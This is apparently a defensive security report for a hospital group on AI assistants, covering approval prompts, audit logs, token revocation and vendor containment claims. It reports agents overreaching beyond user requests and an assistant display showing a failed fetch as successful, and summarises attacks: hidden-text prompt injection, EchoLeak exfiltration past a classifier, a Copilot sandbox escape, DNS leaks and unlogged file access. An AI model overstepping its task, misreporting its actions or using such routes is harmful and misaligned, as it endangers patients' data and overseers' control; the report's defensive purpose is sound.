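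People also approve many agent actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action separately approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%.

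A second group first wrote standing rules that allowed each type of action, forbade it or required a prompt. This group saw about 11 prompts per person instead of 18 but let through more unwanted actions, 148 in all. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when prompted, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions. A third group, whose actions a model reviewed automatically, did better than the second.

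Yan's agent overreached on its own, and nobody was trying to deceive the participants. An attacker who can influence the wording of a request could probably do better than 40%. But people may take more care with their own money and files than in a simulation.

Fatigue probably explains some of the failures in everyday use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports in which agents had damaged files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. Because the reports cover only cases that ended badly, they do not show how often approval fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of what people want. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) extends NIST's warning about too many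 requests, arguing that a system that asks 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times.

AI companies have drawn similar conclusions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue was a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Anthropic has since gone further with its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison reports that auto mode, in which software reviews most actions instead of the user, is now the default on several plans.

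Data-flow tracking can reduce the number of approval requests, because the system needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner, built on top of FIDES, that is given the policies in advance and avoids steps that would trigger a request. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so a user can approve an email that lists ten tasks once instead of approving each action. But a user who vouches for a hostile email has approved everything in it, so the prompt should show the full text.

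The content of an approval prompt matters as much as the number of prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs may lie outside the action being approved. "Send this summary to the supplier?" looks harmless unless the prompt mentions that the summary draws on a personnel file and that the instruction came from the supplier's own email. A system that tracks where data comes from can show both facts. Without that tracking, it has to rely on the model's description, which the attacker may have influenced.

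The hospital group should therefore require approval when an assistant sends something to a new outside recipient, deletes records or changes who can see a file, and let routine internal actions proceed without it. It can also test how well its staff review these requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from the approval. If the group planted 200 harmless but improper requests over a month and staff approved 80, its approval step would be about as reliable as Yan's participants. For staff who handle its most sensitive files, the group should then block these actions instead of asking for approval.

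## Recording what the assistant did and withdrawing access

Blocking actions and requiring approval will not stop every attack. If the disciplinary notes reach a stranger, the hospital group has to find out what the assistant did and cut off any account that an attacker or a dishonest employee is still using.

To reconstruct how the assistant produced an answer, an investigator needs to know who asked, what the prompt was, which sources the assistant retrieved, which tools it called, what code it ran and which outside destinations it contacted. The prompt helps show whether the ward manager asked for the notes or hidden text in a complaint triggered the request. The destinations show whether the notes left the organisation, which affects whom the group has to notify. The answer needs saving too, because an LLM may answer the same question differently the next day.

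### What Microsoft and OpenAI record

Copilot's audit records go to Purview automatically once a tenant has switched auditing on. OpenAI's Compliance Platform lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers download log files of activity in their workspace. The table compares the fields Microsoft documents with the fields that Elastic, a log-search software company, listed for OpenAI's logs as of September 2026.

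| What the investigator needs | Purview's Copilot records | OpenAI's compliance logs |
|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes, with network address and location at sign-in |
| Prompt and answer | Identifiers only; the text is elsewhere | Full text |
| Sources retrieved | Each file, email or site, with its sensitivity label and whether a policy blocked it | Web addresses cited in the answer; data that connected apps returned |
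| Tools called | Plugins, including web search | Names of tools; requests sent to connected apps |
| Code run | No field | No field for the code interpreter |
| Destinations contacted | No field | No field, apart from the connected app |

The missing fields matter most after an attack on the code interpreter. In the escape that Rubrik demonstrated, Purview's record could have listed the document that carried the hidden instructions, but it has no field for the script that Copilot ran. The record also has no field for the request EchoLeak used to send data out when an image loaded in an answer. The hospital group's network logs might show a request from a user's browser, but traffic from a vendor's sandbox never crosses the group's network.

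OpenAI logs the input to tools that its coding agent, Codex, calls, so it could presumably log the code interpreter's input too. Elastic may also have left out some of what OpenAI's files contain. A reviewer can check whether the logs include the code by running a harmless script in ChatGPT and searching the raw log file for a phrase from the script.

Some documented fields are also ambiguous or incomplete. Microsoft describes the plugin field both as the plugins enabled for a conversation and as the plugin that Copilot used, so Copilot may not have called a plugin listed there. Purview flags sources in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's injection classifier, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a document was harmless.

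Microsoft says compliance staff can read the text of Copilot conversations through a separate Purview tool. They must match the text to the audit record by its message identifiers, which fails if the group's retention rules have already deleted the text. According to a Microsoft training page that is partly out of date, Copilot's records omit the device's identity, and auditing does not work for Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off.

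#### How long the records last

OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, so a customer that needs them for longer has to keep downloading them. If OpenAI took 52 days to disclose a flaw, as Microsoft did with one in Entra ID, a customer that had kept no copies would have lost the logs from at least the first 22 days.

Downloads can also stop without anyone noticing. OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs on 5 March 2026 and planned to remove the old one on 5 June. The group should therefore check regularly that new conversations still arrive in its archive.

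OpenAI designed the log files so that nobody can alter them, and they appear within minutes, according to a December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation*, from the data security company Cyberhaven, puts the delay at up to 30 minutes for 99% of events and notes that conversations a user has deleted stay available to the customer for up to 30 days. If an employee clears their chat history before leaving, the group can therefore still collect it, provided it acts in time.

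These logs hold whatever staff typed, including patients' details. Only a workspace owner can grant access to the conversation messages, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. The group should give that access to few people and log their use of it.

### Files missing from Copilot's audit log

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was trying to produce audit log entries to test a product and noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file without the log showing it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, anyone could cause this with any file by asking Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it.

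The finding is well supported. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) described the same gap for files in SharePoint Online. Korman wrote that the log was empty, while Heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Both accounts can be true if Purview recorded that a conversation took place but left out the file.

Copilot still opened only what the user could open, so no permission check failed. The logging gap helped people who misuse their legitimate access. A payroll officer planning to leave could have asked Copilot to summarise salary files one by one, and investigators would later have found no trace of those files in Copilot's records.

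Korman reported the problem at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still listed the fault as being reproduced. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and issued no CVE. On 14 August it told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Pistachio later added that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

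Microsoft first explained the lack of a CVE for the Copilot flaw by saying that it issues CVEs only when customers have to act, then by saying that the flaw was not critical. Within three weeks of the fix, it issued a CVE for the Entra ID flaw, which also required no customer action, so severity seems to have been the test. That test suits flaws that customers can forget once they are fixed, but this fix did not correct the old records, and a hospital that must account for who opened patients' files needed to know that those records might be incomplete. The hospital group should treat any Copilot record from before 18 August 2025 as evidence that Copilot opened the files listed, but never as evidence that it did not open others.

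The flaw also conflicts with NIST's later principle that an agent should not be able to alter its own log. Microsoft has not published the cause, but a user's wording should not affect a record made by the service that releases the file or extract. The group can test this weekly by asking Copilot to summarise a planted file, once with a link and once without. Both requests should produce a record that names the file.

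### Checking access after sign-in

Logs help after the event, but the group also has to be able to stop access while someone is using it. When a program presents an access token, a service such as SharePoint normally checks only the token's signature, expiry time and permissions, without checking with Entra ID that the account still exists. Entra ID applies Conditional Access when it issues the token and again when the program requests a new one.

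An access token lasts an hour by default, according to Microsoft, and 60 to 90 minutes in practice. The refresh token that renews it can last 14 days or more. Revoking a user's sessions cancels the refresh tokens, but an ordinary access token that an attacker already holds keeps working until it expires.

Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made programs less reliable without closing the gap. It also rejected the standard OAuth method by which a service can ask whether a token is still valid, because every request would need an extra call to Entra ID. Its chosen remedy is continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra ID notifies services of important changes:

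1. A program asks Entra ID for a token and indicates that it can handle an early rejection.
2. Entra ID issues the token, which may now last up to 28 hours.
3. An administrator disables the account, and Entra ID notifies the services that take part.
4. The program presents its token, and the service rejects it before its expiry time.
5. The program goes back to Entra ID for a new token, and Entra ID refuses.

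The same thing happens when the user's password changes, an administrator revokes all sessions, or the user is found to be at high risk. Services can also compare the user's network address with the tenant's Conditional Access rules and reject a token at once if the user has moved outside the permitted range. Microsoft aims to enforce the other changes in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

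#### How far CAE reaches

The security company ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) tested these claims. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that 33 of them (4.5%) supported CAE. Those 33 included Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph, which store or provide access to most of what Copilot uses. Azure Storage and Key Vault, where a customer's own agent might keep files and passwords, showed no support for it.

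In ERNW's tests of those four services, SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW measured each combination only three times, so these figures are rough.

CAE protects only the tokens that a program requests in this form. ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs request ordinary tokens for services that support CAE, and an attacker with a stolen refresh token can do the same. Companies outside Microsoft have no public way to build CAE into their services. CAE does not cover guest accounts, and Microsoft lists the browser versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint as unable to handle a token being rejected before it expires.

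Specialists disagree about the 28-hour tokens. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, considers them safer than one-hour tokens because a service can reject them at any moment, which holds when an administrator has just disabled the account. But ERNW points out that an undetected thief triggers no event and can use such a token for more than a day. A customer can cover both cases by setting a sign-in frequency in Conditional Access, which ERNW found cuts CAE tokens back to 60–90 minutes.

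### An account disabled at 09:00

Suppose the hospital group dismisses a payroll officer and disables the officer's Entra ID account at 09:00. The officer has Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise open, and ChatGPT has live and synced connectors. A script is running in the code interpreter. The officer has set up an agent that collects payroll files at a quarter past every hour.

In the table, "no figure" means neither Microsoft's page on CAE nor OpenAI's article on its Compliance Platform gives one. The 10:30 limit is based on a program receiving a 90-minute token just before 09:00.

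| What was in use | When it stops | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot chat | New searches fail by 09:15 if Copilot's tokens support CAE, otherwise by 10:30 | Yes for the tokens; no figure for the chat window |
| ChatGPT chat | When OpenAI removes the user or ends the session | No figure |
| Live connector to SharePoint | By 09:15 with CAE, otherwise by 10:30 | Yes for the tokens |
| Live connector to a non-Microsoft source | When that source cancels its own token | No figure |
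| Synced index | The officer loses it with the ChatGPT chat, but the copy remains and keeps updating | No figure |
| Running code session | When the script ends or the vendor closes the sandbox | No figure |
| Scheduled agent using the officer's permissions | The 09:15 and 10:15 runs may work; the 11:15 run should fail | Yes for the tokens |
| Scheduled agent using its own identity | It continues until someone switches it off | No figure |

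Microsoft's CAE page does not mention Copilot, so the group should ask which kind of token Copilot uses when it searches. For the live SharePoint connector, the answer depends on whether OpenAI requests CAE tokens. Access might end sooner even with ordinary tokens. ERNW cites tests by the security researcher Fabian Bader in which Graph sometimes rejected ordinary tokens after an administrator had disabled or deleted the account, though Bader ran only one series of measurements.

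The ChatGPT session depends on a different system. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that ChatGPT Enterprise can take account changes from a customer's directory through SCIM, a standard for synchronising user accounts. It described removal as quick but gave no time limit, so an administrator should remove the officer in ChatGPT directly, which also ends the officer's access to the synced index. The index's credential belongs to the connector, so disabling an employee's account does not affect it.

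The code session needs no token to keep working on files the officer has already uploaded. Copilot's sandbox should have no network connection for sending them out, but in a sandbox with an open route the script could keep sending them after 09:00.

The scheduled agent is the easiest to forget because it can run with nobody signed in. OpenAI's logs for workspace agents include the schedule that started each run and the type of account that delegated it, and Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview* lists users' automations among the data that customers can export. The group can use these records to find the officer's agents and switch off or reassign each one.

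Even the fastest of these limits may be too slow to stop a theft, since the Drift thief copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. If the group expects trouble, it should disable the account, agents and connectors together before the officer learns of the dismissal.

Withdrawing access can take even longer when someone transfers between jobs. Microsoft warns that a change in group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as SharePoint and Exchange. If the payroll officer had moved to a ward instead, Copilot might have continued to find salary files until the next morning. An administrator can avoid this by revoking the user's sessions after changing their group membership. A script could do this automatically for the hospital group's roughly 31 staff changes a week.

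The group should run a rehearsal to find the missing figures. It can give a test account the same connectors and a similar agent, disable the account at 09:00, and try each service once a minute until access fails. Because ChatGPT's log entries can arrive half an hour late, the reviewer should wait at least 30 minutes after the last successful request before collecting the final logs. If the agent's 11:15 run still succeeds, the agent is probably using its own identity, and the group's leaving procedure needs a separate step to switch the agent off.

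## Comparing vendors' containment statements with public evidence

The hospital group can test only its own tenants, and only from the inside. It cannot see whether another customer's code has run on the same server. For that it has to rely on contracts, certificates and audit reports, which prove different things but are easy to treat as equivalent.

The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how well they show whether an assistant's boundaries hold. The order would change for other purposes. For example, a lawyer seeking compensation would start with the contract, and a data protection officer would start with the independent assessments.

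| Evidence | Who checks | What is in scope | What an outsider may read | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers' findings | The researchers; the vendor often confirms | Whatever they chose to attack | Everything they publish, usually after the fix | That a particular boundary failed |
| Observations from inside a session | The customer | The customer's own sessions | Everything the customer records | How the sandbox behaved that day |
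| Published vulnerability records | The vendor | Flaws the vendor chooses to list | The whole record, which is short | That the vendor accepts the flaw existed |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An independent accounting firm | The controls the vendor describes, over a set period | Little, without an account at the vendor | That those controls worked, apart from listed exceptions |
| FedRAMP authorisation | An assessor and a US government programme | One version of the service | The listing; agencies can see the evidence | That this version met federal requirements |
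| Independent data protection assessment | Privacy specialists working for customers | Personal data under named licences | The full report, if the client publishes it | Which privacy risks remain |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | The vendor's system for managing security | Usually the certificate | That the vendor manages security methodically |
| Bug bounty rules | Nobody | What outsiders may test | All of them | What the vendor regards as a flaw |
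| Contract terms | Nobody, until there is a dispute | The vendor's promises | The standard terms | What the customer can claim if a promise fails |

### Findings and observations from outside

Researchers' findings come first because they are specific. When Rubrik Zero Labs escaped Copilot's sandbox (CVE-2026-32193), it learned more about the barrier between the container and its host than it could have from a certificate. But a finding applies to the version tested, which the vendor has usually changed since. Researchers also rarely publish failed attacks, so a product with no published findings may be strong or may have had little testing.

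Customers' own observations are less dramatic but can be repeated at any time. In *Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment*, the blogger pncnmnp (2026) describes running ordinary system commands through ChatGPT in June. The start-up messages came from gVisor, and a processor setting indicated that gVisor was running inside a virtual machine. OpenAI's user documentation does not mention this design, which is stronger than a plain container.

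The same session showed 56 processors, far more than one user's spreadsheet needs. A commenter who appeared to have worked at OpenAI had said in an online discussion that the containers share them. If that is right, several containers run on one machine, but this does not show whether they belong to different customers.

This kind of evidence can mislead. gVisor reports some made-up values, including the processor's cache size, and a hypervisor can misreport the processor model. pncnmnp saw two different processor models a few hours apart, which suggests that sessions start on whatever machine is free. The tests also ran on ChatGPT Plus, a plan for individuals, and the Enterprise plan could be set up differently.

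The assistant's own account of its work is even less reliable. In the forum post *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user describes an activity display that showed a web page as fetched although the request had failed. A reviewer who trusted the display would have recorded a network route that did not exist.

### Vulnerability records and bounty rules

A vendor that publishes a CVE record for its cloud service acknowledges a flaw in it. In *CVE-2026-41106 Microsoft 365 Copilot Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, published on 2 July 2026, the Microsoft Security Response Center disclosed a flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that allowed a link to redirect users to an untrusted site. Three Microsoft employees had found it, and Microsoft had already fixed it on its servers. The company recorded no exploitation, told customers they did not need to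 do anything, and said it published the record for transparency.

Microsoft rated the possible harm to confidentiality as high, but the record omits when the flaw appeared, when Microsoft fixed it and what data it could have exposed. The hospital group therefore could not tell from the record whether patients' data was at risk in June.

Searching such records by product also misses some flaws. Microsoft listed the sandbox escape under Azure Kubernetes Service, and it issued no CVE for the files missing from Copilot's audit log. Finding no records for an assistant is therefore weak evidence that it has had no flaws. A long list may even be a good sign, since it shows that people are looking for flaws and that the vendor publishes what they find.

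Bug bounty rules show what a vendor counts as a vulnerability, though they are not evidence of security. In a 2025 copy of its rules, OpenAI excludes code that runs inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox, because running code there is an intended feature. Anyone who thinks they have run code outside the sandbox must submit the output of a command that identifies the system. The rules show the output expected inside the sandbox, which includes a kernel version from 2016. A real server would be unlikely to run such an old kernel, and the version fits an imitation kernel like gVisor's. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, called this description "significantly more useful than their official documentation".

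The rules also limit what outsiders can learn about tenant isolation. Testers may use only their own accounts unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, and must stop immediately if they encounter anyone else's data. They must keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises its release, which it aims to do within 90 days. These conditions are sensible, and OpenAI promises legal protection to testers who follow them. Customers still may not learn of a flaw until three months after a researcher reports it, or later if the fix is slow.

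OpenAI has a separate programme for safety problems, including agents that obey an attacker's hidden text. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. That threshold excludes flukes, but it also excludes an email attack that works one time in five, even though an attacker could repeat it until it worked.

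### Audit reports

An independent accounting firm prepares a SOC 2 report under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview*, the auditor judges whether the vendor has described its controls fairly and designed them appropriately. A Type 1 report gives this judgment as of a given date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, which at Microsoft runs from 1 October to 30 September.

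The auditor works from the vendor's description of its controls. If that description does not mention DNS lookups from the code interpreter, the auditor has little reason to test them. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers a report covering 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, which includes the months before OpenAI closed ChatGPT's DNS route in February 2026. A customer can check whether the auditor recorded that route as an exception. If the report does not mention it, the customer learns that the audit's coverage of the sandbox was limited.

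Microsoft's reports also arrive late, usually a few months after the audit period ends. With a three-month delay, a control that Microsoft changed on 1 October 2025 first appears in a Type 2 report at the end of December 2026, 15 months later. Rubrik's February 2026 escape falls in the same audit year, so the report that might mention it was probably still unfinished in early December. To cover the gap, Microsoft issues quarterly "bridge letters", but these are its own unaudited statements.

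It is hard to tell from public pages whether auditors have examined Copilot. Microsoft's lists of services in scope include Copilot Studio, the tool customers use to build agents, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, though the lists may be out of date. In an August post on a Microsoft blog, *Staying Ahead of Compliance*, georgerozo (2025) reported that Copilot was in the Type 1 audits and that Microsoft planned Type 2 coverage for 2026.

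The hospital group can settle the matter by downloading the report with a free trial account and reading the end first. There, Microsoft's managers respond to each exception the auditor found, and a final section lists the controls that customers have to operate themselves. The auditor's opinion does not cover risks that arise because the group has not carried out a control on that list.

### Certificates and government authorisation

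An ISO 27001 certificate covers a company's system for managing information security. *Microsoft365 ISO Report*, an audit report that a Greek university has put online, describes how auditors sampled evidence from different Microsoft 365 services and found no failure to meet the standards. Sampling suits an audit of how a company manages risk, but it does not test whether a particular sandbox contains the code it runs.

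Copilot is also certified under ISO 42001, the equivalent standard for managing AI. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as in scope. According to Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit*, the March 2026 audit recorded no failures and suggested no improvements. Rubrik had escaped Copilot's sandbox the month before. The two results are compatible because the auditors examined how Microsoft governs its AI, so the certificate is not evidence that the sandbox is secure.

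OpenAI is clearer about which products its certificates cover. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, marks ChatGPT Enterprise as in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a privacy standard. It lists Codex separately but has no row for the code interpreter inside ChatGPT, which probably falls under ChatGPT Enterprise. Only the system description in the SOC 2 report could confirm that. The ISO 27001 certificate is public.

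FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, examines a defined service against federal requirements. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform had received Moderate authorisation, but the authorised version is a separate workspace. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that this workspace has extra access restrictions, that its web version offers only the basic chat mode, and that release announcements for the commercial product do not necessarily apply to it. The document's feature list does not mention data analysis.

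The hospital group would buy the commercial version, so the authorisation is little evidence about the code interpreter its staff would use. FedRAMP did put ChatGPT Enterprise on its list of services to handle first, noting that it "guarantees data separation and protection". Such a guarantee is a condition for getting on the list, and the entry does not explain how OpenAI keeps customers' data separate.

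### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

European law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation handles personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The customer usually writes it, relying on what the vendor has disclosed. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) is a template that public bodies can adapt for Copilot, based broadly on a sample from the Irish regulator. It saves work, but a hospital that fills it in without asking further questions is mostly repeating Microsoft's account of its own product.

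SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, hired specialists to assess Copilot, and they found four high risks. In December 2024 SURF advised schools not to use Copilot for the time being, as PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reported. SURF and the Dutch government's purchasing office then negotiated with Microsoft, and the updated assessment ran to 217 pages, according to PPC Land.

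Privacy Company's summary of its own assessment, *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), lists two medium and nine low risks. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's 18-month retention of pseudonymised usage data. The assessors wrote that some of Microsoft's measures were not yet sufficient or "cannot yet be verified". The low ratings apply only to organisations that take the recommended precautions, including blocking Copilot's access to Bing.

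Kimmijser (2026) reports in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that both medium risks remained in the May 2026 reassessment. Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's public sector business in the Netherlands, stresses that the diagnostic data includes no customer data and that the Dutch bodies consider responsible use possible.

Neither medium risk concerns the sandbox or the separation of tenants, so the assessment ranks low as evidence of containment. However, it led Microsoft to make changes, which no certificate did. The assessors worked for customers, published what they could not confirm, and had enough buyers behind them to put pressure on Microsoft. A single hospital group would not have that bargaining power, but it can read the report, check that it has taken the same precautions, and press Microsoft on the points the assessors left open. The assessment covered the paid education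 licence, so the group should check that its own licence works the same way.

### Contract terms and self-assessments

In its terms for Copilot, Microsoft commits to "data isolation between tenants" but can decide how to achieve it. It acts as a data processor, which handles data on the customer's instructions, and gives prompts and answers the same contractual protection as mail in Exchange and files in SharePoint. If another hospital reads the group's files, the group has a claim under these terms, but it can pursue that claim only if someone notices the breach.

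Microsoft's containment promise has exceptions. Under a 2025 version of the terms, Copilot's web searches went to Bing under a separate agreement, and Microsoft was an independent controller of that data, legally responsible in its own right for how it used the data. Neither the EU Data Boundary nor Microsoft's commitments under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covered those searches. Agents added to Copilot can also have their own terms.

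Vendors also publish answers to standard questionnaires. Microsoft 365 has been listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register since June 2020. Its first-level entry is a self-assessment, a long series of yes, no or "not applicable" answers with room for an explanation. Nobody outside Microsoft checks the answers, but they are still useful because it is easier to hold a vendor to a specific written answer than to a general claim. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company embraces zero trust, and Microsoft says that Copilot aligns with it, but a customer could not test either statement.

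### Five assistants compared

The table lists the main containment statements for five products. "Not stated" means the vendor's pages on the subject contain no answer. "Not checked" means the question is open, and a buyer should look up the vendor's current documentation. The cell names the source if a statement comes from someone other than the vendor.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude | Gemini | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore |
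|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 for the code interpreter; 2025 for tenant terms | Early December 2026 | 2026 for retention | May 2026, from Microsoft's test | April 2026 |
| Tenant separation | "Data isolation between tenants", through Entra authorisation and role-based access | Not stated | Separate prompt caches for each organisation; otherwise not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
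| Permission handling | Only data the user may access | Connected apps use the permissions of the connected account and the app | Not checked; refused a forbidden file in Microsoft's test | Not checked; refused a forbidden file in Microsoft's test | Code uses the role the customer attaches |
| Sandbox type | Isolated virtual machine in Azure; product and version not stated | Sandbox; type not stated | Container for the developers' tool, according to Real Python; assistant not checked | Not checked | MicroVM |
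| Network access | No traffic in or out | No external web requests or API calls | Claude Code goes through a proxy with approved domains; assistant not checked | Not checked | Customer chooses full, "limited" or private-network access |
| Session lifetime | New machine for each run, destroyed after the session; length not stated | Not stated | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Retention | No data kept in the sandbox; customer's rules for chats; diagnostic data up to 18 months | Workspace policy; deleted chats go within 30 days; some temporary files expire after 48 hours | Enterprise customers can set 30 days or more for chats, projects and artifacts | Not checked | Not checked |

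Developers who use OpenAI's code interpreter through its API get more precise figures than ChatGPT's users. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* reports that the API's containers start with 1 GB of memory and expire after 20 idle minutes. ChatGPT may well use other settings.

#### How the network statements compare with the record

The table shows vendors' statements about network access for the assistant's own code in three products, and researchers have contradicted or qualified all three. The evidence includes Rubrik's sandbox escape for Copilot and the DNS lookups that BeyondTrust and Unit 42 reported for AgentCore.

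OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's Python environment "cannot make external web requests or API calls". A DNS lookup is neither, so the statement would have been accurate even while data was leaking through DNS.

OpenAI's help page also leaves out routes that the company built on purpose. In January 2026 Willison found that the container still had no outbound connections, but that ChatGPT could install software packages through a proxy and download files from the web into the container. A reviewer who read only the help page would not know about the proxy. Microsoft's wording for Copilot is much easier to test, since a single successful lookup or connection would disprove it.

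### What the statements leave out

Vendors rarely state whether two tenants' code can run on the same machine. Microsoft describes sessions as separate from each other, but that would also be true of two virtual machines on one server. Rubrik reported finding no other tenant's code on the machine it reached, but Microsoft has since repaired that system, so the finding may be out of date. Customers need to know whether tenants currently share machines to judge how much a single sandbox escape could expose.

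Vendors' containment statements also often leave out the services inside the vendor's own network that a sandbox can contact. The failures in Copilot and in ChatGPT's package service both involved an internal service, which a promise about internet traffic does not cover. Customers do not reliably learn when a vendor has fixed such a flaw on its own servers. Microsoft publishes some of these fixes as CVEs, but the detailed accounts of ChatGPT's two network flaws came from Check Point.

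Microsoft says only that its policies for Copilot align with frameworks "including ISO 27001, SOC 2, and General Data Protection Regulation", not that an auditor has tested the code interpreter. The interpreter's virtual machines run in Azure, which has its own SOC 2 report, while Copilot falls under Microsoft 365. A customer could read the reports for both without finding who examined the connection between the container and the service on its host, which is where Rubrik got through.

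Vendors often omit session length as well. Microsoft's FAQ mentions timeouts for long-running tasks but gives no figure. Without knowing the session length, a reviewer cannot judge how long a hostile script could keep running after an administrator disables the account.

Retention rules have exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files not saved to the user's library can expire separately from the chat, in some cases after 48 hours. If the ward manager uploads a supplier's brochure on Friday afternoon and security staff start investigating on Monday morning, the brochure and its hidden instructions may already be gone. A file saved to the library, however, remains after the user deletes the chat. Anthropic's retention setting for Enterprise customers does not apply to several features, including any that run Claude Code in the cloud.

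### Why vendors withhold detail

Vendors have some good reasons for not publishing everything. Microsoft attributes the restriction on SOC 2 reports to AICPA rules, and one confidential audit is a practical way to serve thousands of customers who could not each send inspectors. The restriction is also mild, because a serious buyer can get an account to read the reports. But it is a poor reason to leave the names of the services in scope off a public page.

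Vendors are plainly justified in keeping a flaw secret, but only until it is repaired or shortly afterward. The record for CVE-2026-41106 appeared when the flaw was already harmless, so including the dates and the type of data at risk would not have helped attackers target Copilot.

The general argument for secrecy is that describing a sandbox helps people break it. A vendor can reasonably limit a list of internal services and their software versions to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, because the list would save an attacker days of work. But the argument does not justify keeping the type of barrier secret. pncnmnp identified gVisor from a personal account with a few commands, and anyone planning an attack could do the same.

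Microsoft also discloses more about Python in Excel than about Copilot's code interpreter. *Data security and Python in Excel* explains that user code runs in a "hypervisor isolated container" under an account with minimal rights, that Microsoft assumes everything in the container is malicious, and that it creates the containers in advance and destroys each one after use. If these details are safe to publish, a comparable description of Copilot's code interpreter should be too.

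Vendors may also hesitate to publish containment details because customers could treat them as promises, and vendors want to be free to change their designs. This is probably the most practical obstacle and the easiest to remove. If a vendor dates its statement and commits to notifying customers of changes, it can still rebuild its sandbox whenever it needs to. Otherwise, customers have to guess whether a page from April still describes the service in December.

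### Questions to put to a vendor

The group should ask for written answers from someone authorised to speak for the vendor, and accept a confidentiality agreement if the vendor requires one before giving details. A vendor asked about its code interpreter could truthfully answer "Our products are ISO 27001 certified" and reveal almost nothing about the interpreter. The table describes what a sufficient answer would contain.

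| Question | A sufficient answer contains |
|---|---|
| Does another customer's code ever run on the same server as ours, or on the same kernel? | A separate yes or no for the server, the virtual machine and the kernel, and the name of the barrier between customers, for each region and plan |
| Which services can code in the sandbox contact? | A complete list that includes services on the host and any package proxy, which of them tenants share, and where the vendor enforces the limit |
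| Which software isolates the code? | The engine's name, its version, the date of the last update and the longest delay before the vendor applies a security fix |
| When does a session end, and what survives it? | An idle limit and an absolute limit in minutes, and what happens to files, running programs and credentials at each |
| Which audit tested the code interpreter? | The report, the audit period, the passage that describes the feature, the auditor's tests and any exceptions |
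| When will you tell us about a flaw you fixed on your own servers? | A deadline in days, the lowest severity that triggers a notice, and a promise to name the product we bought |
| How would you know whether anyone had used such a flaw against us? | The logs that would show it, how far back they go, and whether we can get the entries for our tenant |
| What do our retention settings not cover? | Each excluded feature and type of data, including sandbox files and diagnostic data, with a period for each |
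| What may we test ourselves? | Written permission for named tests between two tenants we own, and the right to show the results to our regulator |
| How will we learn that one of these answers has changed? | Notice before the change, or on the same day if the change is an emergency repair |

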